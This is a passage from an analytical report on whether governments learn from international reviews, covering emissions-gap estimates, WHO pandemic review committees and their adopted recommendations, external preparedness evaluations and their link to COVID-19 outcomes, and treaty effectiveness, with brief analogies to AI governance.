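Emissions have risen through most of this history. The dialogue's report noted that emissions grew more between 2000 and 2010 than in any of the previous three decades, although the IPCC had published four assessments by the end of 2007. In 2025 they reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly the same as in 2024. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which cites the latest Emissions Gap Report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

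The emissions gap is the difference between the emissions expected under countries' pledges and the level needed to meet a temperature goal. UNEP concluded in October 2026 that it is no longer possible to stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. On the best path it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, but countries' pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 percent even if fully met.

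The remaining gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes, or 6 billion for staying below 2°C. The first figure looks better than it should because UNEP used a less strict scenario than the year before. Under the earlier scenario, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes, according to UNEP's own summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

One explanation is that governments learned the science but still lacked the incentive to act on it. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, like the state in the earlier example that releases a risky AI system because half the loss would fall on others. Governments' behavior in negotiations is consistent with this. In 2018 Saudi Arabia threatened to block the summary of the 1.5°C report over a passage stating that existing pledges were too weak, which it would have had little reason to do if it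 had not understood the passage.

The main objection is that governments did change course, because expected warming has fallen considerably since 2015. Dawn reports that the world was then heading for about 4°C, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin put warming under the first Paris pledges at about 3°C. UNEP's later figures appear in *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

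| Year of estimate | Warming by 2100 under existing policies | Warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4°C | about 3°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The estimates use different methods, so small differences between them mean little. Changes in method alone accounted for about 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. Still, over the period, expected warming has fallen by about 1.2°C under existing policies but only about 0.4°C under pledges, so most of the progress has come from governments bringing their policies closer to their pledges.

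Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in this progress and finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. But solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts expected ten years ago. Part of the fall in expected warming may therefore mean only that the old forecasts were too pessimistic.

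Learning about the climate and cheap solar power may both help explain why governments cut emissions. Once solar power was cheap, a government could cut emissions without having learned anything new about the climate. But it became cheap partly because a few governments had subsidized it when it was expensive, as Germany did from 2000. They did so partly out of concern about the climate, though they also wanted jobs and energy security. Learning by a handful of large economies may therefore have made it cheaper for everyone else to act. The International Energy Agency told delegates at the dialogue that benefits other than climate protection were in many cases the real reason governments acted, and that climate policy should make use of them.

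## Reviews after outbreaks and whether their recommendations were adopted

The health reviews start from a failure that has just happened, often with thousands of deaths, whereas the IPCC reports on a danger that builds up over decades. If Reiter is right that states learn mainly from high-impact events, governments should be unusually likely to learn from these reviews.

The International Health Regulations of 2005 came into force in 2007, after the SARS epidemic showed how quickly a new disease could spread. They require every state to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee of outside experts, decides whether to declare such an emergency and then issues non-binding recommendations. States may restrict travel and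 trade more than WHO advises if they have scientific grounds. When a restriction seriously interferes with traffic, the state must explain it to WHO within 48 hours and reconsider it within three months. A state that ignores these duties faces no penalty.

### How a review committee works

After a major outbreak, WHO's Director-General convenes a review committee, usually at the request of member states, and chooses its members for their expertise. Many work for governments. The committee on the 2009 influenza pandemic included the head of disease control at Indonesia's health ministry and a division director from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Such members can take what they learn back to their governments.

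That committee's report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), describes how the committee worked. It questioned officials, vaccine companies, journalists and some of WHO's harshest critics in sessions open to the press, and it showed governments a draft of its conclusions before finishing. WHO gave it full access to internal documents, and members signed non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal papers. Anyone reviewing a serious AI incident would need similar access to a company's records.

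The arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that WHO appoints and staffs the committee that reviews it. The committee still faulted WHO in 2011 for rewording its online descriptions of a pandemic without notice and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. It found no evidence that vaccine makers had influenced WHO's decisions and rejected that charge. The second weakness, which matters more for teaching governments, is that the committee did not assess how individual countries had performed, so a government could read the report without finding its own mistakes.

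The committee reports to the Director-General, who passes the report to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states. Only the Assembly can amend the regulations, and it does not have to act on a committee's advice. In 2011, the Assembly passed a resolution urging governments to support all 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*.

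### The reviews of 2011, 2016 and 2021

| Outbreak | Committee's report | Recommendations | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | May 2011 | 15 | The world is ill-prepared for a severe pandemic |
| Ebola in West Africa, from 2013 | May 2016 | 12 | The regulations are sound, but states have not put them into practice |
| COVID-19 | May 2021 | 40 | States' failure to meet their obligations helped to prolong the emergency |

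The Assembly told the Ebola committee to check what had been done about the 2011 recommendations, which two of the committee's 16 members had helped to write. The committee found, in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), that six of the 15 recommendations could have reduced the impact of Ebola, which killed more than 11,000 people. Four of those six were only "partially achieved" after nearly five years. One of the six was to strengthen WHO's capacity to respond to a long emergency. When Ebola struck, the core team at headquarters that monitored outbreaks worldwide and assessed their risks had four people.

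The committee gave two explanations. Few national leaders knew much about the regulations or were willing to pay for them. Because the 2009 pandemic had turned out to be fairly mild, critics also accused WHO of overreacting and wasting money, which made it a poor time to ask governments for more.

The accusation may also have slowed WHO's response to Ebola. WHO received the first formal report of the outbreak in Guinea on March 13, 2014, and laboratories identified Ebola about a week later. The virus had reached Liberia by the end of the month, but WHO didn't declare an emergency until August 8. In July 2015, an expert panel listed several reasons for the delay, including poor communication among senior staff, reluctance to challenge governments, and the criticism WHO had received for its 2009 declaration. The formal review had found WHO's alarm in 2009 reasonable given what it knew at the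 time, but WHO's staff seem to have paid more attention to the critics, which would fit Levy's point that people can learn the wrong lesson.

Progress on the Ebola committee's own advice was also slow. The committee wanted a ten-year preparedness plan ready for the 2017 Assembly. WHO's *Role of the IHR in the Ebola Outbreak and Response* records that the 2017 Assembly asked for further consultation, and that the 2018 Assembly welcomed a five-year plan. COVID-19 appeared about a year and a half later.

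In *Post-Ebola reforms: ample analysis, inadequate action*, Moon and colleagues (2017) compared seven major reports on the epidemic. The reports largely agreed on the need to improve states' compliance with the regulations, the sharing of research and data during outbreaks, and the way WHO and the wider humanitarian system respond. Moon and colleagues found that governments and agencies had made some progress, but judged it far from sufficient. Moon had been the lead author of one of the seven reports and presumably wanted to see it adopted, but the 2016 committee's count of unfinished work is consistent with that judgment.

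The reviewers did not fully agree. *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (Fidler, 2015) criticizes the July 2015 panel for not dealing adequately with the problems in global health governance that had become apparent. A government that wanted to delay could wait for the next report.

After COVID-19, WHO's *Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health Regulations (2005)* was again told to check on earlier recommendations. Such follow-up is useful but tends to come after the next disaster. *Functioning of the International Health Regulations during COVID-19* (Okwo-Bele, 2021) notes that many people had blamed the regulations, while the committee mostly wanted states to carry them out better. The same had been true in 2016.

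### An emergency fund

The 2011 committee proposed a fund of at least $100 million that WHO could draw on in an emergency, and gave governments two years to create it. The Assembly did not approve the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, with a target of $100 million, until May 2015. By then Ebola had given governments a strong reason to pay. They had seen little reason to do so earlier because the pandemic they remembered was mild.

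The matching figure suggests that the earlier report influenced the later decision, although officials could have chosen a round number like $100 million independently. The 2016 committee treated the new fund as progress on the 2011 recommendation. This is about as close as the health reviews come to showing that governments adopted a specific remedy that a review had proposed.

The delay did harm, but the fund's design improved in the meantime, evidently because its designers had learned from the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Under the 2011 proposal, WHO could have spent the money only during a declared emergency, after getting a spending plan approved. WHO could not have used such a fund until August 8, 2014, when it declared an emergency, almost five months after the first report from Guinea. The fund that governments created pays for WHO's initial response and does not require a declaration. In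 May 2018 WHO released $1 million from it for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that it never declared an international emergency.

### A warning short of an emergency

The 2005 regulations had no level of alert below an international emergency. The 2015 panel asked for one, and the 2016 committee developed a version called an International Public Health Alert. The committee expected the alert to help when WHO is worried but has not declared an emergency, and governments are unsure what to do. It thought WHO could introduce the alert without amending the regulations.

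WHO already had a graded alert for influenza pandemics before 2009, a scale of six phases. The 2011 committee found that the scale had more phases than there were different responses, and suggested three. A graded alert helps only if each grade calls for a different response from governments, so the 2016 committee wanted WHO to publish the criteria for each alert and the actions and money it would trigger.

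WHO had still not introduced the alert when COVID-19 began. On January 23, 2020, its emergency committee was divided over whether to declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. The reviewers had described the same problem and proposed the same remedy five years earlier. WHO declared the emergency a week later. No one can know whether an alert on January 23 would have changed what governments did, especially since many did little after the full declaration.

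The 2021 committee proposed another version, a World Alert and Response Notice. Negotiators then discussed an "early action alert" while amending the regulations, but left it out of the final text. The amendments, which the Assembly adopted on June 1, 2024, instead added a level above the existing emergency. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency" when a communicable disease is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption.

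Nine years after the first proposal, the regulations have a graded alert, but the new grade is for situations that are already very bad. The reviewers wanted an earlier warning about events that were not yet emergencies. The new grade may still help to mobilize governments in a severe outbreak. One likely reason for the choice is that a low-level alert would be issued more often, and a country named in one could lose trade and tourists over an outbreak that never became serious.

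### Restraint in travel bans

The 2011 committee recommended that WHO press states to justify any restriction that went beyond its advice, ask them to reconsider where appropriate, and share their reasons with other governments. By 2016 WHO was doing much of this, routinely looking for such restrictions and following them up, but governments had changed much less.

During the Ebola epidemic, WHO advised against any general ban on travel or trade. By April 1, 2015, it had recorded 570 reports or rumors of restrictions, involving 69 countries. More than 470 of them concerned measures that did not interfere with travel, such as temperature checks and questionnaires. WHO followed up on the other 100 and judged that 41 did interfere, for example by closing borders, refusing visas or canceling flights. Only 40 percent of the states that WHO asked for confirmation replied. In December 2015, when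 the epidemic was nearly over, 34 countries still had disproportionate measures in place.

Some governments told WHO that their measures were not "health-related" and so fell outside the regulations. Few called their measures quarantine, which the regulations plainly cover. Suspending flights and visas was common. Nine airlines also temporarily stopped flying to the affected countries, partly because they could not be sure of evacuating crew who fell ill. All this made it harder to get doctors and supplies into West Africa.

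Governments ignored the same advice on a much larger scale in 2020. When WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on January 30, it did not recommend any restriction on travel or trade. By February 27, 38 countries had told WHO about measures that significantly interfered with traffic, and others had presumably acted without reporting. The UN World Tourism Organization reported that by late April all 217 destinations it tracked had some restriction. The April figure is weaker evidence of defiance, because by then the virus was nearly everywhere and governments were also confining their own citizens at home.

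Governments that disregarded advice on border measures may not have failed to learn, since the advice itself may have been wrong. The 2016 committee acknowledged that the evidence on these measures was weak. In late February 2020, WHO accepted that restrictions might be justified at the very start of an outbreak if they gained a few days to prepare. The 2021 committee went further. *IHR Review Committee の勧告*, a Japanese research group's summary of its report, lists among the key messages that a precautionary approach to travel measures can allow early action against a new pathogen with pandemic potential. On this subject, the reviewers seem to have changed their minds after seeing what governments did, rather than the reverse.

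Better evidence would probably not have settled the matter, because a minister who closes a border looks decisive at home while much of the harm falls on people in another country. The 2016 committee suspected that many governments screened arriving passengers in order to look decisive. Travel restrictions also give countries a reason to report outbreaks late, which makes everyone less safe. South Africa lost many of its international flights within days of reporting the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021.

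The 2016 committee considered penalties but thought them inappropriate and of little value. It preferred that WHO name on its website any state that would not justify an excessive restriction, and tell the Assembly. This was a form of the social pressure that Johnston described. The 2024 amendments created a committee of states to help countries carry out the regulations, but expressly made it non-punitive. Governments remain free to go beyond WHO's advice, and thirteen years after the first review they had accepted no new limit on that freedom.

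### Amended regulations and an unfinished agreement

COVID-19 led to far more negotiation than the earlier outbreaks. In 2021 the Assembly set up a working group of governments to consider the findings of three reviews (WHO 2021). This gave the reviewers a direct route to negotiators. Governments then opened two sets of talks, one on amending the regulations and one on a new pandemic agreement.

The reviews influenced the amendments less than this sequence suggests. The 2016 committee had advised against amending the regulations, partly because it expected talks to take years and distract governments from their existing duties. Governments began the process with their own proposals, and the United States submitted the first set in January 2022. The final text came into force on September 19, 2025. Besides the new level of emergency, it provides for better coordination of funding for poorer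 countries and requires each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. Both changes respond to complaints the reviewers had made repeatedly.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO, citing the organization's handling of COVID-19 and its "failure to adopt urgently needed reforms", among other reasons. His administration rejected the amendments that July, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. American officials under President Biden may well have learned from the pandemic, but those lessons did not carry over to the next administration. WHO also lost its largest government donor, which makes recommendations that cost money harder to carry out.

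The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. WHO calls it legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it comes into force.

The annex is meant to set the terms on which countries where a dangerous pathogen appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return get a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement already says that participating manufacturers should make 20 percent of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The 2011 committee had proposed that makers of influenza vaccine contribute 10 percent of every production run. The agreement included a similar minimum fourteen years later and covers many more diseases.

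Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, and on May 22, 2026, the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival plans, one from the African group and one from the European Union. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and binding contracts with WHO. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, who may use them on what terms, and when a user's duty to share benefits begins. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum requirements, which would leave WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. By December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly from the African group and an alliance called the Group for Equity, had submitted draft contracts.

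These disagreements are about money and control, so no review of COVID-19 could resolve them by supplying more facts. A country that hands over a sample before the terms are settled gives up its main bargaining advantage. Many poorer countries waited a long time for vaccines in 2021, so they have reason to insist on firm terms.

In June 2026 WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) asked heads of government to help finish the annex. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported a similar concern from one of the agreement's architects. In September, however, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found some delegations content to go slowly because so much was at stake. They showed signs of convergence but reached no consensus, and were still discussing what should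 count as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

### Did the reviews teach governments anything?

The record suggests that the reviews supplied proposals for later use more than they taught governments lessons. The 2011 report proposed both the contingency fund and the donated share of vaccines, but governments accepted each only after a worse outbreak than the one the report covered. If the report had persuaded them, they would probably have set up at least the fund before Ebola, since $100 million is a small sum when divided among more than 190 countries.

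There is also little evidence that the reports reached the people whose minds needed to change. The 2016 committee blamed low awareness of the regulations "at the highest levels of national governments". A health official may have read and agreed with the whole 2011 report, but the finance minister who controlled the budget had probably never heard of it. None of the three committees recorded what governments believed before and after its work, so learning inside health ministries could have gone unnoticed.

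Many governments may not have needed the lesson. The 2016 committee pointed out that some of the poorest countries could not pay for basic health care, let alone a system to detect outbreaks. These countries could understand a recommendation and still be unable to follow it. Lack of money does not excuse richer countries, which could have paid.

WHO's staff learned more than its member states did. The staff began to follow up on travel restrictions, and after Ebola WHO built a new emergencies program. This is unsurprising, because the committees studied WHO's conduct in detail but not that of individual governments. The scoring visits by foreign evaluators are partly meant to fill that gap.

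It is still useful to prepare proposals in advance. After a disaster, governments are willing to act for perhaps a year or two, and the 2016 committee warned that the momentum from Ebola was "likely to be short-lived". A proposal experts have already worked out can go to a vote while that willingness lasts. The fund went to a vote in time, but governments still had to negotiate the annex on pathogens from an early stage, and it is unfinished almost seven years after COVID-19 appeared. The reviews seem to have had the most effect when they gave governments a specific and fairly cheap proposal that didn't require them to give anything up. They had the least effect on travel bans, where governments would have had to give up a power they wanted to keep.

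## Outside evaluation of countries' readiness for outbreaks

For years, WHO relied mainly on countries to assess their own readiness for outbreaks. Article 54 of the International Health Regulations requires governments to report on how they are carrying out the rules, and in 2010 WHO gave them a questionnaire to score their own capacities each year. After Ebola, reviewers advised WHO to stop relying on self-assessment alone, and in February 2016 it introduced the Joint External Evaluation.

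### How an evaluation works

A government has to volunteer for an outside evaluation. Its officials first score the country, and then a team of foreign experts visits for about a week. *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2026) describes a visit to Vanuatu in June 2025 by 11 experts from nine countries. They met national specialists, visited sites, and agreed with their hosts on scores and priority actions in 19 technical areas. The evaluation report is public, and the government is supposed to base a national action plan on it. WHO recommends a new evaluation every four or five years.

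Each technical area has several indicators, scored from 1 to 5. One covers whether the country's laboratories can test for priority diseases. In the tool's first edition, a country scored 1 if its laboratories could perform none of ten core tests, 2 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 4 for five or more. To get a 5, it also needed a national system for buying supplies and checking quality. If a health ministry gives itself a 4 because its laboratories have the equipment for five tests, but the visitors find that one of the machines has had no reagents for months, they may argue for a 3. The two sides then have to settle on a score.

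The yearly self-report also uses five levels, but it is compulsory and nobody from outside checks it. Since 2021 it has covered 15 capacities with 35 indicators. That year 184 countries submitted a self-report, while only about half of the world's countries have ever had an outside evaluation.

### Governments' scores and outsiders' scores

In 2017, governments gave their own laboratories an average of 81 out of 100, according to *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*. Outside evaluators gave laboratories an average of 2.8 out of 5, or 56 out of 100. The two averages cover different groups of countries, so the comparison is only rough.

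Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*. They matched 108 outside evaluations in 93 countries with self-reports from the same year and put both on the same scale. In 2016–2017, governments scored themselves 20 points, or one full level, higher than the evaluators did. The gap fell to 8 points in 2018–2020 and 6 points in 2022–2023.

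Governments may have learned from the visits to judge themselves more strictly, but there are other explanations. The largest fall came when WHO replaced the old questionnaire with one that added a five-level scale. WHO also rewrote indicators to match the two tools more closely. The study mostly compares different countries in different years, so it cannot show whether any government marked itself down after a visit. In the latest period, 25 of 28 indicators showed no statistically significant difference, but with only 22 evaluations the study could easily have missed moderate gaps. Its authors also work for WHO, which runs both tools.

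Officials' and visitors' scores agreed best for countries with very low capacity. When a poor country reports that it can barely detect an outbreak, it is probably right. The scores differed most around levels 3 and 4. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that, at those levels, officials may count a capacity because it exists, while visitors ask whether it works.

### What countries did afterward

The evidence on whether evaluated countries improved is much weaker. But evaluation can become part of a government's routine, as it did in Sierra Leone. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how officials there rescored the country every year from 2018 to 2021, using both tools. People from human health, animal health, the environment and national security met for two or three days with WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention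 and other partners. Small groups had to produce evidence for each score and defend the score before the whole meeting. This probably helps officials learn, since someone from another ministry can challenge a flattering score. But many of the people giving the scores also run the programs they score.

Repeat evaluations would be a better test, but there have been few. In the data that Bishowkarma and colleagues used, 52 evaluations took place by January 2018, so those countries were due for another by early 2023, but at most 15 of the 108 evaluations through 2023 could have been repeats. COVID-19 caused part of the delay by stopping almost all visits for more than a year. Hosting an evaluation also requires money and a willing government.

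Even a higher score on a second visit would be hard to interpret. WHO revised the tool in 2018 and 2022, so a country could move up or down a level because the level's definition had changed. Donors can use a report to decide what to pay for, but they also spent more on outbreak preparedness after Ebola and COVID-19 and might have paid for the same improvements without an evaluation.

Average self-reported scores have risen since reporting began, and some evidence suggests that these scores reflect real differences between countries. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of 2010–2016 in which a 10 percent higher self-score was associated with 14 to 20 percent fewer cross-border disease incidents. This correlation does not show that the scoring itself helped.

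### Did the scores predict what happened in COVID-19?

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher Joint External Evaluation scores tended to have more COVID-19 deaths per million by July 2020. The same was true of the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking of 195 countries that needs no government's consent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce the Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, and it ranked the United States first. After the study adjusted for other differences between countries, neither score predicted deaths. The share of people aged 65 and over did, and each extra percentage point went with a death rate about 10 percent higher.

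Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, studied 91 countries. After adjusting for age, access to health care, government restrictions and other factors, they found that countries with high evaluation scores had more reported COVID-19 deaths after three months, but no significant difference after six or twelve. High-scoring countries did, however, have fewer deaths from other infectious diseases in 2019. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* later found a similar contrast in 96 countries.

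One reason may be that the tool mainly scores whether a capacity exists, rather than how fast a country can expand it. Under the laboratory indicator described above, a country that can perform five kinds of test earns a 4 whether it can process a hundred samples a day or a hundred thousand.

But these studies relied on reported deaths, and countries differed enormously in the share of deaths they recorded. Jain and colleagues note that in April 2020 the United States was approaching 4 million tests, while Nigeria, with almost two-thirds as many people, had done about 7,000. A country that hardly tests will report few deaths however many people die. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich and to have older populations, which were much more vulnerable to the virus. These differences in testing and age both make well-prepared countries look worse than they were.

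Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected for both in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They took estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and divided each country's figure by the number of deaths it would have had with American COVID-19 death rates at each age. For example, an older country with 24,000 excess deaths, where American rates would produce 30,000, has a ratio of 0.8. A younger country of the same size with 15,000 excess deaths, where American rates would produce 10,000, has a ratio of 1.5. The older country has more deaths but did better given the age of its population. Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11. Afterward it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better.

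Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) extended the work to the Joint External Evaluation in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. The table shows the difference in death rates associated with a 10 percent higher evaluation score, holding national income constant.

| Measure of deaths | First 100 days | First 300 days |
|---|---|---|
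| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 1% higher | 6% higher |
| Estimated total COVID-19 deaths | 13% lower | 8% lower |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 19% lower | 15% lower |

Only the result in the last row is statistically significant. In that row, the link was strongest for countries' capacity to detect disease and close to zero for their capacity to respond.

The main weakness of both studies is that they depend on death estimates from a single source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Where few deaths are recorded, the institute infers the total partly from a country's other characteristics. If those are related to preparedness, the estimates may already contain some of the link that the studies then find. The 2023 result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from WHO or The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths. One author of both papers,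 Christopher Isaac, worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so he had a stake in the index's reputation.

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used estimates from the same institute for 177 countries and reached the opposite conclusion. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died, and adjusted for more factors, including altitude, season and smoking. Neither the evaluation scores nor the index had a meaningful link with either outcome, but higher trust between people was linked to fewer infections. They estimated that if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, there might have been 40 percent fewer infections, provided that trust was the cause.

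European countries count deaths fairly well, so testing the index there depends less on modeled deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52), but by July 2021 they tended to have fewer (−0.55). The group is small, and the richer countries may have had other advantages. The New Zealand research center PHCC found that the index predicted age-adjusted excess deaths well in non-island countries but not in island ones, perhaps because an island could keep the virus out by closing its border.

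The early finding that prepared countries did worse was probably an artifact of differences in population age and poor counting of deaths. Whether the scores predict success in a pandemic is less clear, because the result depends on which death estimates and adjustments are used. The scores seem to be a better guide to how countries handle ordinary outbreaks, which most countries face in most years.

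### Why governments care about scores

A score can influence a government even if it predicts little. In *Politics by Number*, the political scientists Kelley and Simmons argue that ratings put pressure on governments in three ways. Campaigners and opposition parties at home can use a bad rating against the government. The rating may embarrass the responsible minister or agency in front of foreign colleagues. Investors, donors and other governments may treat the country differently. Kelley and Simmons expect the pressure to be strongest when a respected body publishes comparable ratings regularly and draws a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable performance.

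Kelley and Simmons tested this on the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking, which began in 2001 and places countries in three tiers. In 2004 the department added a watch list between the second and third tiers. Kelley and Simmons looked at how soon countries made all forms of trafficking a crime. In a given year, countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so as countries outside it. In one version of the analysis, the figure was 1.9 times for the second tier, 4.9 for the watch list and 7.2 for the third tier. A first demotion to the watch list or below roughly doubled the chance of a new law by the third year.

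US law linked aid to the ratings, which could explain their effect, but the government rarely imposed sanctions, and being in the report made a difference even for countries that received no American aid. Kelley and Simmons also found no sign that the State Department picked countries that were about to pass laws anyway. They acknowledge that their statistics cannot prove causation. They also measured new laws rather than any fall in trafficking, and ratings from a less powerful government or organization might carry less weight.

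Much of the response was probably tactical, because governments wanted to escape the watch list, but some governments may also have learned from it. Before the American reports, most governments did not systematically collect information on trafficking or would not share it. The yearly inquiries gave officials a reason to find out what was happening in their own countries.

The Joint External Evaluation has few of the features that made the trafficking report effective. It is voluntary and infrequent, it has no pass mark, and WHO did not design it for comparing countries. The Prevent Epidemics project has made it more like a ranking by averaging the scores into a single number out of 100 and labeling countries below 40 "not ready". Haider and colleagues observe that politicians compare their countries' scores with those of neighbors and rivals anyway.

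### How scores go wrong

Once a score matters, a government may try to improve the indicator while neglecting what the indicator is supposed to measure. It can write an emergency plan that nobody rehearses, or buy laboratory equipment without budgeting for supplies. The evaluation is vulnerable to this because, as Jain and colleagues point out, it focuses on whether policies and systems exist, which is easier to demonstrate than their quality.

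Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on who is in the team and what they know. A host government that could influence the choice of evaluators would have a reason to prefer lenient ones, and even strict evaluators must agree on scores with the officials they are judging. Leniency is hard to detect from the published report, because a high score can reflect either a lenient team or a well-prepared country. Some governments may have the opposite incentive and accept low scores to attract aid.

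A government can also decline to take part. Only 2 of the 108 evaluations were in the Americas, partly because some countries there invite outsiders to review their self-reports instead. Voluntary participation weakens the studies of COVID-19, because countries that volunteer for evaluation may differ from those that don't. An independent index solves this problem but relies on public information, so it can miss what a visitor to a laboratory would see.

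### Speed in real outbreaks

In July 2021, public health experts proposed measuring what countries do when an outbreak happens. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detecting it, and complete seven early actions within another 7 days. These include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the affected communities.

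*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) assessed 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against the 7-1-7 target. Countries detected 54 percent of the events on time, reported 71 percent on time and completed the early response actions on time for 49 percent. They met all three targets in only 27 percent of events. They did best with viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, meeting all three targets in 6 of 11 events. They did not meet all three in any of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles and polio.

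The countries chose which events to include, so these percentages are weak evidence of their usual performance. Thailand's figures are more informative because they cover every event that met its national criteria. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports on 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. Thailand met the detection target in 85 percent of them, the notification target in 73 percent and the response target in 83 percent, but it met all three in only 50 percent. None of the events in hotels met all three targets, and a national surveillance score would probably not reveal that weakness.

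Bochner and colleagues also used the real events to check the Joint External Evaluation. They listed 291 factors that had delayed or sped up a response and found that 85 percent matched one of its indicators, so the tool mostly covers the right subjects. The unmatched factors included distrust of health authorities and outbreaks in remote or conflict areas. Of the factors to which they could assign a level, 81 percent required a 4 or 5. The median country in Jain's study had only half of the maximum score, so many countries could gain a level or two and still respond too slowly.

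The target doesn't count outbreaks that nobody notices, so better surveillance could make a country's record look worse. Officials also judge their own performance, and the date when an outbreak began is often uncertain. Still, the target is harder to meet with paperwork than an indicator that requires a plan, and it shows officials how long each stage took. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to a fast response was a lack of readily available money and other resources. Bochner and colleagues cite a study from Nigeria in which a standing fund for outbreak investigations cut the median response time from six days to two.

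## Whether treaties do better than dialogues

The governments that ignored WHO's advice on travel during COVID-19 were already bound by a treaty, the International Health Regulations. Even so, many people assume that treaties are stronger than dialogues and that governments settle for a dialogue when they can't get a treaty. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, for example, calls treaties the strongest governance tool because they give every state the same clear duties and leave companies no unregulated country to move to.

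### What 224 studies of treaties found

The largest test of this assumption is a synthesis that Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022 after ten years of work. Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. They found 224. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, according to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

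Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the researchers found no significant effect. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

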